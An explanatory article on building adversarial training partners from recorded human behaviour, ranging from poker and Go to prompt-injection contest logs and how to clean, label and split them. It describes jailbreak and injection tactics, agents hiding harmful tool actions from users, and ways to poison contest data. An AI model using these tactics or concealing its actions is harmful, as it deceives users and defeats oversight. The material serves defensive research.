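# Training adversarial agents on recorded human adversarial behaviour

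## What it means to train against recorded human adversaries

Adversarial training hardens an AI system (the defender) by having it practise against an opponent (the adversary) that tries to make it fail. The defender might be a poker program, a program that plans security patrols, or a language model that reads its owner's email. The adversary might be an opposing poker program, or a model that plants a malicious instruction in one of those emails.

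An obvious way to build an adversary is to train it on records of what people have already done. These include game replays, hacking competition entries, incident logs from deployed products, and transcripts of red-teaming, the practice of hiring people to break a system before criminals do. An adversary trained this way should behave roughly as the people in the records did. The alternatives are to write its tactics by hand or to let it learn from scratch against the defender. Training on records is hard to judge because a defender trained against such an adversary will later face new people, some of whom will do things that nobody in the records did.

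### The loop, and the words for it

In each round of training, the adversary acts, the defender responds, and a rule scores each of them. A learning algorithm then adjusts one or both to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An adversary built from human records can stay fixed during training, or it can start by imitating the recorded humans and keep learning.

With language models, a round has a few more steps. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the defender starts an ordinary task, such as answering a question from the web, and the adversary can typically write in only one place, perhaps a single search result. A check discards attacks that break the rules of the exercise, and the adversary gets no reward for them. The defender then continues from the point where the planted text appears. The adversary's score depends on whether it reached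 its goal, while the defender's depends on both resisting the attack and finishing its user's task, because otherwise the defender could win every round by refusing to do anything.

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. A policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation: "with a pair of aces, raise nine times in ten" is a fragment of a poker policy. A reward is the number that comes back after an action, such as the chips won at the end of a hand. Reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for the policy that collects the most reward, as when a program plays a million hands and the bets that tended to win chips become more frequent. What it maximises is the average value of a sum, which Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, write as the return, the total of all rewards from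 the present step *t* to the end of the episode at step *T*:

G(t) = R(t+1) + R(t+2) + … + R(T)

A curriculum is the order in which a learner meets its training experience. Narvekar and colleagues give the example of Quick Chess, a children's game that starts with only pawns on a five-by-five board, then adds the king, and works up to full chess. In self-play, the adversary and defender learn against each other or against copies of themselves, as when a Go program plays its own earlier versions. Self-play fits Narvekar and colleagues' definition of a curriculum because the opposition gets harder as the learner gets better, although the people who use it seldom describe it that way.

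Two further ideas come from game theory, and much of the argument about recorded adversaries turns on the gap between them. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, define both for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let u(d, a) be the defender's average winnings when the defender plays policy *d* and the adversary plays policy *a*. A best response to *a* is whichever *d* makes that number largest:

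BR(a) = the d that maximises u(d, a)

Now let *v* be what the defender earns in equilibrium, where both sides play so well that neither can gain by changing. The exploitability of *d* is how far below *v* the worst possible opponent can push it:

ex(d) = the maximum, over all a, of v − u(d, a)

A defender that plays optimally against the recorded humans can be the easiest possible target for a new opponent, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose a win scores one point and a loss minus one, and the recorded players throw rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. The best response is to throw paper every round, which wins half the rounds, loses a quarter, and so gains 0.25 points a round on average. The equilibrium policy picks at random and averages zero against everybody, so *v* is zero. Always-paper has an exploitability of 1, the worst the game allows, because anyone who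 notices the habit can win every round by throwing scissors.

The attacks on language models are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to produce material that its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by presenting a request for malware as a scene in a novel. A prompt injection gets a model to follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them, as when hidden text on a web page tells an assistant to send its user's files to a stranger. Wallace and colleagues divide injections into direct ones, where the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and indirect ones, where the instructions are in material the model reads during a task, such as that web page.

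### From poker tables to language models

*Opponent Modeling in Poker* (Billings, Papp and colleagues, 1998) reports that the poker program Loki did well in its first games over the internet, until some opponents worked out its habits and changed their play to exploit them. The team then had Loki model its opponents. For each one, it kept a table of weights, one for every pair of hidden cards the player might hold, and updated the weights after each bet. A raise made strong hands more probable and weak ones less so, by an amount based on how often that player had folded, called or raised in similar situations. One copy of this version played against nine copies of the basic program at $2/$4 stakes. After 100,000 hands it was about $5,000 ahead, while the basic copies had lost more than $550 each on average. Both versions also won consistently against people on a chat server, but luck swung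 those results so much that the team could not say whether the modelling had helped.

Later game programs instead used human records as a starting point for learning. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) recounts that AlphaGo's designers first trained a network to predict the next move in 160,000 games between strong human players. Training a model to predict what a person did in each recorded situation is called behavioural cloning. The cloned network played at about amateur third-dan level, and self-play from that starting point produced a network that beat the clone in 80% of games. AlphaGo Zero then reached superhuman strength without using any human games. DeepMind (2019) also started AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, from human replays. AlphaGo did not need to resemble the people it would face, so its success is weak evidence that a clone makes a good stand-in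 for them.

For language models, the records came from red-teamers, public competitions and an online game whose players attacked one another's prompts. Trained adversaries soon followed. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) traces them to work in 2022 that used reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward and the defender held fixed. Methods that train both sides came next, and *ACEA* (2026) names five of them. Self-RedTeam has a single model play both roles, while MAGIC uses two separate models so that the two objectives don't conflict. In 2026 OpenAI scaled up the approach with GPT-Red, a self-play adversary that used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model.

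### Three sources of adversaries

If researchers can now train adversaries from scratch, the case for using records has to rest on how faithfully they capture human behaviour. The right move often depends on the opponent. In a poker example from Billings and colleagues, a player who probably holds the second-best hand should fold against a strong, cautious opponent but not against a weaker one who bluffs too much. The defender can't work out which kind of opponent it faces by reasoning about ideal play, but it might be able to from a log of the opponent's past hands. Records also contain human errors and tastes, which a designer would be unlikely to think of including.

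Records of human attacks are in limited supply. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the system, says that human red-teaming yields valuable examples of successful attacks but cannot supply the volume and variety that training needs. Wallace and colleagues add that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in such datasets and stay vulnerable to adversaries who adapt. Both statements deserve some caution because they come from a company explaining why it built an alternative. Still, the arithmetic behind them is hard to dispute, since a red-teaming exercise takes people weeks to design and run, and a training run can use its output many times over.

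Designing adversaries by hand gives the experimenter control. For the Loki experiments, Billings and colleagues adjusted the program's betting parameters to make a "tight" player and a "loose" one, otherwise identical to the original. They then dealt every hand ten times, rotating the seats so that each player held each set of cards once. This cancels out most of the luck, so differences in winnings mostly reflect differences in decisions. The method works only because the programs keep no memory of earlier deals, whereas a human who had already seen the cards could not play the same deal again as if it were new.

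A designer can also write down an attack that nobody has tried yet, and that therefore appears in no log. The purest hand-designed adversary is a mathematical model of a perfectly rational opponent, whose best moves a computer works out from the rules. It considers every option in the model, including those that no human has ever picked. Preparing for such an opponent is pessimistic, however. *Bayes' Bluff* (2012) argues that equilibrium play in poker prepares for an optimal opponent and so doesn't exploit the weaknesses of real ones. Scripts and templates, by contrast, are limited to what their author thought of.

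Self-play never runs out of opponents, and their difficulty keeps pace with the defender. This is attractive when the range of possible attacks grows faster than any team of people can explore it. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes this as the position of companies whose models now browse the web, edit files and talk to other models. But a reward for winning does not encourage the adversary to win as a human would, so it may spend its time on attacks that no person would attempt and miss some that people find natural. Wallace and colleagues, whose adversary did better than human red-teamers on one set of scenarios, warn that people may still come up with classes of attack that the adversary has not found.

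Plain self-play also has a known weakness in games where strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A learner that trains only against its latest opponent will move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating the previous strategy each time but making no overall progress. Yin and colleagues point out that most real games have some of this circular structure, and that standard self-play can then fail to reach an equilibrium.

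In practice, people mix these sources. AlphaGo trained first on records of human games and then through self-play. Most attacks on language models, whether written by a person or a machine, follow a hand-written rule about what the adversary may change.

### Two different failures

A defender can score well throughout training against recorded human adversaries and then lose to live ones. This might happen for two separate reasons, which need different fixes.

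One is that the adversary copied the humans badly. In the earlier example, the defender throws paper because its training partner favoured rock. If the real players throw scissors half the time, and rock and paper a quarter each, that defender loses an average of 0.25 points a round. The learning algorithm found the best response to the wrong opponent, and the error would not show up in any training score.

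It is easy to build an inaccurate model of an adversary from recorded behaviour. In rock-paper-scissors, counting moves is enough, because the observed frequencies approach the player's true policy over many rounds if the player doesn't change. Counting fails in poker because players who fold never show their cards, so the record contains an action without the situation that prompted it. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) argues that existing methods fail to model even opponents who never change their strategy in small two-player games. Red-team transcripts plausibly share the problem, since they preserve what the attacker typed but not the ideas the attacker considered and dropped, or the reason for giving up. *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (2020), a study of opponent modelling in a real-time strategy game, cites earlier work in which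 a correct model of the opponent gave the best results and a wrong one led to major losses. A blend of three candidate opponents did better against an unknown player.

The other failure can happen even with a perfect copy. If the recorded people favoured rock, the adversary does too, and the defender learns to throw only paper. It will then do badly against a newcomer who favours scissors, or against one of the original players who works out what it is doing, as Loki's opponents did in the 1990s. Johanson and colleagues found the same brittleness in full-scale poker, where best responses often lost to opponents other than the one they were computed to beat. A more accurate copy doesn't fix this and may make it worse, because it lets the defender specialise further against one group of people.

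A defender can do well in training and lose in deployment either because the adversary it trained against was a poor copy of human behaviour or because the defender over-specialised in the recorded tactics. These results alone don't show which failure occurred. Comparing the adversary with human behaviour held out of its training data can reveal a poor copy. Detecting an over-specialised defender requires testing it against opponents whose tactics are not in the records.

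## Collecting and preparing the records

Both checks need records that neither the adversary nor the defender has trained on. Whoever prepares the data has to set these aside at the start, which requires knowing who made the records and what is missing from them.

### Who attacks, and why

Game replays are the tidiest records. The players wanted to win, the rules define the legal moves, and the file usually lists every move in order and the result. AlphaGo was trained partly on such records of human games. But the players were trying to beat another person, not find a program's weaknesses, and the replays don't record why they chose their moves.

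Paid red-teamers look for weak spots, and their employer can ask them to explain their approach. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) note in *Guarding the Guardrails* that the tactic labels in one dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, draw on the red-teamers' own descriptions of their strategy. But the employer usually picks the target, so the transcripts reveal little about which targets an attacker would choose. In a classroom version of the exercise, Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack an Italian language model and collected 1,364 conversations, about 28 per student.

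Ordinary deployment logs contain what people try when nobody has asked them to attack. Most of the traffic is harmless, so researchers first have to find the attacks, as the WildTeaming project did when it mined chat logs for jailbreak tactics. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) started instead from screenshots that users of Luda, a Korean social chatbot, had posted on a fan forum. Even there, 300 of the 609 dialogues contained no test of the chatbot. The rest included technical tests and attempts to "tame" Luda into a sexual companion, a task a security team might not have thought to assign. The users also chose what to post, and presumably left out many dull failures.

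Security incident logs record the most realistic adversarial behaviour, since the attackers stood to gain from the crime. These logs are also the least complete records, because investigators find what an attack left behind, such as a phishing page or a malicious email, but seldom the drafts that failed.

Most of the usable numbers come from prize competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming Challenge of spring 2025, in which entrants attacked 22 language models acting as agents, meaning that they could use tools such as a database or a web shop. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, including one with a medical clerk that must not reveal other patients' records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a later contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena,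 which had 13 models and 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and then gave its user no sign of it. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a contest against an email assistant. An entrant's email had to reach the assistant, get past the defences and make the assistant send a particular message.

| Competition | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Successes per 100 attempts |
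|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 | 3.4 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2 |
| LLMail-Inject, first phase | 621 | 370,724 | about 3,000 | 0.8 |

The last column gives successful attacks divided by attempts, so it differs from one of the published figures. Zou and colleagues report an overall attack success rate of 12.7%, but they divide by user sessions, each of which apparently held several attempts. Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts and report rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing the 12.7% directly with these rates would wrongly suggest that agents had become much harder to attack within a year.

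### What gets into a log

None of these collections is a fair sample of what attackers can do, partly because competitors do what the prizes reward. Zou and colleagues offered $171,800 in prizes, partly for the number of successful attacks and partly for speed and for being first to break a model. Paying by the number of successes encourages entrants to find one template that works and change the details. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the largest group of near-identical successful attacks contained 63, all from one person. Each pretended that the conversation was a simulation with its own control panel, and together they worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Abdelnabi and colleagues gave more credit for harder levels and earlier solutions, which pushed people towards the difficult defences instead. An adversary trained to imitate either group of competitors will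 also learn the behaviour that the prhize rules encouraged.

An agent trained on the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena log will mostly imitate the 50 most active entrants, who produced about 88% of the activity. Entrants could reuse a trick that worked on one model against the next, so a tactic may be common in the log because it's effective or because two or three prolific entrants liked it.

Incident logs have the opposite gap, because they omit attacks that nobody noticed. The Arena gives some idea of what they miss. Most of its 8,648 successful attacks would have given a user reading the agent's reply no reason to report them. The organisers knew about them only because a program checked which tools the agent had used.

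Keeping only complete successes loses information too. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, detectors caught about 183,000 emails, and 34,000 of these (19%) made the assistant call its email tool, compared with only 7,200 (4%) of the roughly 180,000 that the detectors missed. Wording that gave an attacker strong control over the assistant was evidently easier to detect. A team that saved only the 3,000 complete successes would discard most of the evidence about how people control the model, and would need that evidence if the next product ran without those detectors.

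Finally, people aimed all of these attacks at systems that their makers have since replaced or will replace soon. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against every model in the contest and two others. 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, since entrants had found 344 of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. How well an attack transfers depends heavily on the model it was found on. No attack found on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the attacks found on Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Only 44 attacks, under 2% of the collection, were found on Opus, so sampling the records evenly would teach an adversary mostly how to beat weak defenders.

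### Labelling outcomes and tactics

It's better to record each condition for a successful attack separately than to give each attempt a single success-or-failure label. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts at the Arena, but nearly half of those attempts counted as failures because the reply failed the contest's other criteria, usually by revealing the attack. The harmful action still matters to anyone training a defender, and a single label would hide it. Abdelnabi and colleagues use separate flags for whether the email reached the assistant, whether a detector caught it, whether the assistant called the tool, and whether it filled in the right details.

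An attack's outcome also depends partly on luck. The Arena judged each attack on one try, and when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Even on the Claude and GPT models, where 50% or more of the reruns succeeded, a good share failed. A success rate over several reruns would be a more reliable label, but researchers can measure it only while the original model is still available.

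Labelling the tactic is harder than labelling the outcome. Giarrusso and colleagues tagged all 1,364 of their conversations by hand, using seven families of tactics such as impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. They allowed several tags per conversation because attackers combine tactics. When a dataset has hundreds of thousands of entries, a language model has to do most of the labelling. Dziemian and colleagues had one describe up to eight tactics in each submission, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. Software grouped these by similarity into nearly 1,000 clusters, and a model summarised each cluster from ten samples. A second model condensed the list, and the team checked the result by hand. The final list had 27 tactics, and each attempt used four on average.

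The reliability of such labels depends on how fine the categories are. Abdelnabi and colleagues used three broad categories (direct instruction, obfuscation and social engineering), and when they checked 200 of the model's labels by hand, 198 were right. People disagree more when they have to judge intent. Three annotators sorted Luda's users by what the users seemed to be testing for, and reached an agreement score of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Choi and colleagues dropped 30 of the original 639 screenshots because the annotators could not settle on a label. This makes the data cleaner but leaves out ambiguous cases, which a deployed defender will also meet.

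Different schemes also divide the same attacks into different categories. *SoK* (2026), a survey that maps several lists of prompt-injection tactics onto its own, splits "offer reward and punishment" from the Arena's list into an incentive and a threat. Abdelnabi and colleagues found 12 families of technique in their second phase, while the Arena lists 27 tactics. So a claim that an adversary "knows 20 tactics" means little without the list behind the count. Outside researchers sometimes can't check how attacks were classified. According to Giarrusso and colleagues, they have no access to the internal technique tags in Anthropic's 2022 collection of red-team transcripts.

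### Restoring what the attacker saw

Behavioural cloning works only if the record shows each situation as the person saw it, and logs often don't. A StarCraft player sees only the parts of the map near their own units, while a spectator may see everything. An adversary trained on the spectator's view will learn to send its army towards a hidden base that the human could only have guessed at. If the file stores the players' commands, the game engine can run them again and show the map as one player saw it. If only a video of the match survives, someone has to estimate what the player could see, and any mistakes will carry over to the clone.

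Logs of attacks on language models can also contain information that the human attackers didn't have. The Arena's organisers hid the models' names behind random aliases, so an adversary that gets the real name from the log can learn to tailor its attack in a way that no entrant could. LLMail-Inject entrants saw only which of their objectives they had met, not the assistant's reply, so the reply shouldn't be part of the adversary's input.

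The training data should include the attempts that came before each success. Teams that eventually beat the LLMail-Inject defence that used a language model to screen emails made an average of 506 submissions before their first success, compared with 89 for a simpler text classifier. An adversary trained only on winning emails would learn to imitate the final result, but not how people used feedback on earlier attempts to reach it. The LLMail-Inject records include timestamps and a code for each team, so researchers can reconstruct the order of each team's attempts.

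Less of a conversation can be recovered from screenshots, because they omit anything that had already scrolled off the screen. Choi and colleagues used software to read the text from the images, then hired someone to correct typos, delete stray text and restore the emojis that the software had missed.

### Removing rewordings and splitting the data

The Arena's organisers removed duplicates by computing a short fingerprint of each attack's text and deleting repeats for the same model and scenario. This catches only exact copies, since changing one letter gives a new fingerprint. A program can find rewordings by turning each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and looking for lists that nearly match. Dziemian and colleagues found the family of 63 this way after the contest. They left the repeats in their statistics and said it was unclear how best to remove many attempts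 by one person that follow the same strategy.

Some of that information may be worth keeping, because if real attackers copy each other, a realistic adversary should too. One reasonable compromise is to store a single copy of each attack and record how often it appeared and how many people sent it.

Rewordings do the most damage when they appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose a dataset has 100 attacks, made up of five tactics in twenty rewordings each. A random split that puts 80 attacks in training and 20 in the test will, on average, put sixteen rewordings of each tactic in training and four in the test. A defender that learns to resist only the tactics it has met will stop all 20 test attacks, for an attack success rate of 0%. If the test instead consists of all twenty rewordings of one tactic, with none of them in training, the same kind of defender will fail every time,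 for a rate of 100%. Real defenders will fall somewhere between, and a random split cannot show where.

The same problem occurs in other fields. *Refnd* (2026) examines models that predict how well small protein fragments kill microbes. After a random split, 1,494 test fragments closely resembled something in the training data and only 231 were clearly different, so the overall score mostly measured performance on near-copies. Many phishing pages also resemble one another, because criminals build them from the same ready-made kits. The data rarely show which kit a page came from, so *PhreshPhish* (2025), which presents a dataset of phishing sites, removed test pages that were too similar to the training pages.

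It makes sense to split records of human adversaries by person, date and tactic. Splitting by person stops a defender from getting credit for recognising one entrant's favourite template. Splitting by date imitates deployment, where the defender always faces attacks that came after its training. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting their data by team and phase. Their second phase is a particularly good test set because the organisers blocked attacks from the first phase and paraphrases of them, so entrants had to find different attacks.

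Splitting by tactic is awkward because each attack uses about four tactics, and every record that contains the held-out tactic has to leave the training set. The most common tactic in the Arena, claiming a legitimate reason for the harmful action, appears in 138,511 attempts, so holding it out would remove half the data from training. Emotional manipulation appears in only 1,152 attempts and had the lowest success rate, so holding it out would test very little. A tactic of intermediate frequency is more practical, such as framing the task as a simulation or game (9,263 attempts). Repeating the exercise with other tactics is more informative than relying on any single one.

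One experiment can also test several kinds of novelty. *The Model's Tell* (2026), which studies how to detect attacks that extract private text from a model, uses four test sets, one for each combination of familiar or new documents with familiar or new attack templates. If a detector fails only on the sets with new templates, it had memorised the familiar ones. The same design would work with people and tactics in place of documents and templates.

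Researchers have to split the records into training and held-out sets before they train the adversary. If they split only the defender's data and train the adversary on the whole collection, the adversary will use the held-out tactics during training, and the defender will have practised against the tactics meant to test it. Releasing the records publicly creates a similar leak, since later language models may have been trained on the published attacks before any experiment begins.

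### Consent, poisoned entries and access

Consent is fairly simple in a competition. Abdelnabi and colleagues told entrants that the submissions would be published, and the inboxes under attack were invented. Deployment logs, however, contain real people's conversations, and an incident log might include the data that the attacker stole. Luda's users published their own screenshots to amuse other fans, but they might not have agreed to their use in training an AI system. Removing every trace of identity would make it impossible to split the data by person, so each person needs a code, and a random one is usually enough.

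Anyone can enter a public contest, including someone who wants to make the next defender worse. That person could submit hundreds of attacks written in the style of a bank's security notices, so that a defender trained on them starts ignoring the real ones. Or they could plant a phrase in many harmless entries, so that the defender learns to treat it as a sign of safety. With activity as concentrated as it was in the Arena, one persistent entrant could have a noticeable effect. Limiting the number of records from each person helps, as does retraining without each of the largest contributors in turn to see whether the defender's behaviour changes.

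The organisers disagree about who should have the records. Abdelnabi and colleagues published everything, including the attacks. Zou and colleagues planned to keep their 4,700 selected attacks behind a private leaderboard to prevent misuse and to stop developers from overfitting to them. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen but not against any proprietary model. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Government AI institutes in Britain and the United States received the full set.

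A trained adversary should be guarded at least as carefully as the records it was trained on, because it can write attacks that aren't in them. Even prompting a model with a list of tactics can produce some working attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a prompt built from their 12 families of tactics and asked for 500 new attacks, with no feedback from the targets. Ninety worked against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2. Adversaries trained to attack are much stronger. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and on real products, including an AI-run vending machine. A company that restricted access to its red-team transcripts but released an adversary trained on them would have protected very little. It could instead run the adversary on its own servers, let approved teams test their defenders against it, and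 log what they ask it to attack.

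## Building an adversary that imitates the records

The easiest way to build an adversary is to replay a logged attack against the defender, word for word or move for move, and see whether it works. If the adversary has to respond to what the defender does, someone has to train a model on the log, either to copy whatever the recorded people did or to favour the choices that turned out well for them.

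### Replaying attacks unchanged

Replay works best when the attacker acts only once. A malicious email sits in the inbox until the assistant reads it, so its text can stay the same whatever the assistant was doing beforehand. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena used replay to test how well attacks transferred between models. Replay is also a sensible check after a repair, since an attack that previously succeeded should now fail. The attacks are also certain to be ones a person would write, since they come from records of human attacks.

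However, a recording can't react to a new opponent. A poker player who called a small bet in the log might have folded to a large one, but the replay calls either way. The same problem affects recorded conversations. Suppose a recorded jailbreak takes five messages, and each time the new defender replies, there is an 80% chance that the attacker's next message still makes sense. With four replies in between, only 41% of the replays will make sense to the end. Many of the others will fail because the attacker's messages don't fit the defender's replies, which makes the defender look safer than it is.

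Recorded attacks also become less effective over time, as the Arena's did against the newer Gemini model, and newly written ones can do better. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from the same contest, removed the human-written attacks, and had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 write new ones. GPT-Red beat both the human red-teamers and GPT-5.5, which was prompted for the task but not specially trained for it.

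Replays are also limited as training material because the defender can memorise their wording. A team can create more attacks by rewording recorded ones or recombining tactics found in the logs, but an adversary that responds to the defender needs its own policy.

### Behavioural cloning and its errors

Behavioural cloning treats the log as a list of pairs, each with a situation *s* and the action *a* that the person took. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to maximise the total log-probability of the recorded actions:

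maximise over θ: the sum of log π_θ(a | s) over all recorded pairs (s, a)

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to action *a* in situation *s*. The logarithm heavily penalises giving a recorded action a very low probability. A recorded action adds about −0.1 to the total if the model gave it a probability of 90%, and about −4.6 if the model gave it 1%. For the rock-paper-scissors players in the earlier example, the total is highest when the clone throws each move exactly as often as they did. The formula does not reward winning, so a clone of people who favour rock will keep favouring it even when that loses.

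Cloning is enough when games are short and the log covers most of the situations the adversary will face. In long games, small errors can do a lot of damage because the clone is trained only on situations that people reached. When it plays by itself, one odd move can take it into a situation where it has nothing to imitate, which makes another odd move more likely.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound on this damage in 2010. Suppose the damage at each step of a game is between 0 and 1, and the clone departs from the human's choice with probability ε in the situations that humans reach. In the worst case, the damage is 1 at every step from the first mistake on. With ε = 0.001 and a game of T = 100 steps, a first mistake on step 1 does 100 units of damage, one on step 2 does 99, and so on, so the expected total is about 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or roughly 5. Ross and Bagnell's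 bound, T²ε, gives 10. Both figures grow roughly with the square of the game's length, so a game twice as long can have about four times the damage. If the clone can recover straight after each mistake, the expected damage is Tε = 0.1.

The usual remedy is to let the clone play, ask people what they would have done in the situations it got into, and retrain on their answers. This is practical for a video game, but for an adversary cloned from a hacking contest, it would require bringing the hackers back to label its situations.

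Compounding error may not fully explain why some clones perform badly. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, built simulated robot tasks and wrote scripts to produce demonstrations with some of the quirks of human ones. On two tasks, clones that chose a new action at every step failed almost completely, even with unlimited fresh data, while clones that committed to 25 actions at a time did far better. This fits the compounding explanation, because a clone that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to go wrong. But Park and Levine cite recent work in which a clone that chose every action separately, from a slightly out-of-date view of the scene, did as well as one that committed in advance. They leave the question open.

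Their robots had no opponent, and a game-playing adversary that picked 25 moves at a time without seeing its opponent's responses would be easy to beat. They also found that success kept rising long after the clone's score on held-out data had started to get worse, which probably matters more here. A team that chooses its clone by prediction score alone might therefore discard the best one, so it should also test the candidates in play.

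### Why clones are weaker than the people they copy

A clone can match how often the recorded players make each move in every position and still win less often than they do on average. Suppose half the recorded players are experts who find the right move 90% of the time, and half are beginners who find it 50% of the time. Winning takes ten right moves in a row, so the experts win 35% of their games and the beginners 0.1%, for an average of about 17%. A clone that sees only the current position plays as if a new player were chosen at random before every move, so it finds the right move 70% of the time and wins less than 3% of its games.

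The remedy is to give the clone more context. If it can see the whole game so far, it can infer whether it is imitating an expert or a beginner and keep playing at that level. A designer can also supply such information directly by adding the player's rating to the input or, as in AlphaStar, a strategy taken from a recorded game.

Averaging can help. If good players agree on the right move but blunder in different ways, a clone that always takes its most probable action will avoid most of the blunders. It will also be more predictable than any of the people it copied, which is a weakness in an adversary.

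### A clone from sixteen games

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested how useful a clone trained on very little data could be. They used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. For each of five kitchen layouts, they kept 12 to 17 recorded games between pairs of people, each about 1,200 time steps long. Because they had so little data, they described the kitchen to the clone with 64 hand-built features, such as where the nearest onion was and which way the cook was facing. They split the games into two groups and trained a clone on each, one as a training partner and the other as a stand-in for an unfamiliar human at test time.

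Some clones got stuck repeating the same action forever, for instance by walking into each other. The team added a rule that a clone in the same position for three steps takes a random action. When paired with copies of themselves, most clones scored about as well as an average person on three of the layouts, but much worse on the other two. One of those two requires the non-obvious trick of passing onions over a counter instead of carrying them around it.

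The team then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with the clone as its partner, and compared it with agents trained only with other agents. Sixty people each played all five layouts with one of the agents. The clone-trained agent did better than the others on three layouts and about as well as the best of them on the other two. It did better partly because it was more flexible. In one kitchen, it had learned to use both pots, while the self-play agent used only the top one and stood waiting for soup as its human partner filled the bottom one.

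For building an adversary, the participants who didn't cooperate are at least as interesting as those who did. Many ignored the cooking and watched the agent or got in its way. Carroll and colleagues suspected that they were testing when the agent would fail, and excluded their games from the main analysis. With every game included, the clone-trained agent's advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The clone-trained agent had no practice with such players because its training partner was a clone of people who were trying to help.

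Because Overcooked is cooperative, the main result doesn't carry over to opponents. A partner's mistake hurts both cooks, and an agent that expected perfect play loses the most. In a competitive game like poker, an agent that planned for perfect play does at least as well as it expected when its opponent makes a mistake. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two tiny games. The agent expects 3 points in the competitive game and gets 7 when the human slips, but it expects 8 in the cooperative game and gets 1. A defender trained by self-play in a competitive game is therefore protected from the other player's mistakes in a way that a self-play cook is not, provided that self-play has come close to perfect play, which nobody knows how to check in an open-ended conversation.

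The lessons about building clones apply to adversaries too. An adversary made from a few dozen attack transcripts will probably need its designer's help to make sense of the situation, and it will probably be weakest at tactics that take several coordinated steps. Cloning an opponent adds another problem, because the defender gets a reward for finding and exploiting the clone's errors.

Training with a poor clone can produce a worse agent than training with no clone. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) returned to Overcooked with a harder task, in which a single model had to cope with many kitchens and had no hand-built features. This time, agents trained with ordinary clones did worse than self-play agents when paired with simulated people. Yang and colleagues point out that a network with random starting parameters begins, in effect, by predicting that people act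 at random, so scarce human data is used up on learning the basics. They instead trained the network by self-play first and then cloned the human games from there, so that the human data was needed only for learning how people fall short of good play. The resulting clones were more competent and coped with new kitchens. The likely drawback is that wherever the records are thin, such a clone will act like a self-play agent and not like a person.

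### Learning from what worked

Offline reinforcement learning uses the results in the log as well as the actions. It is offline because the model learns from recorded games without playing new ones. A second network, the critic, estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. The advantage of an action is how much better it looks than what the policy would do on average:

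A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − the average of Q(s, a′) over the actions a′ that the policy might take

The cloning objective then gets a weight, *w*, for each recorded action:

maximise over θ: the sum of w(s, a) × log π_θ(a | s) over all recorded pairs (s, a)

If *w* is always 1, this is plain cloning. If *w* is 1 for actions with a positive advantage and 0 for the rest, the model imitates only actions estimated to be better than its usual ones. Suppose a player does well for 39 turns, then loses the game with a blunder on the 40th. Cloning would copy the blunder too, and copying only the winners' games would discard all 40 turns. Offline reinforcement learning can keep the good turns and drop the blunder. It imitates only recorded actions because the critic has no data on others and may badly overrate them.

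In *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) used this method to build Metamon, an agent that plays competitive Pokémon. Each player brings a team that the opponent can't see at first, and on every turn both players choose at the same time whether to use a move or switch to another team member. Metamon's training data came from 475,000 human battles played on a popular website since 2014. Each battle gave one example from each player's side.

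The website's logs show what a spectator saw, which leaves out the hidden parts of both teams. Grigsby and colleagues worked through each battle, noted every detail it revealed, and filled in the rest from statistics on which teams people usually bring. They then rebuilt one player's view from the first turn, with that player's team complete and the opponent's still hidden. Wrong guesses do some harm, because if the program gives an expert a strong move they didn't have, the log will seem to show the expert choosing a worse one.

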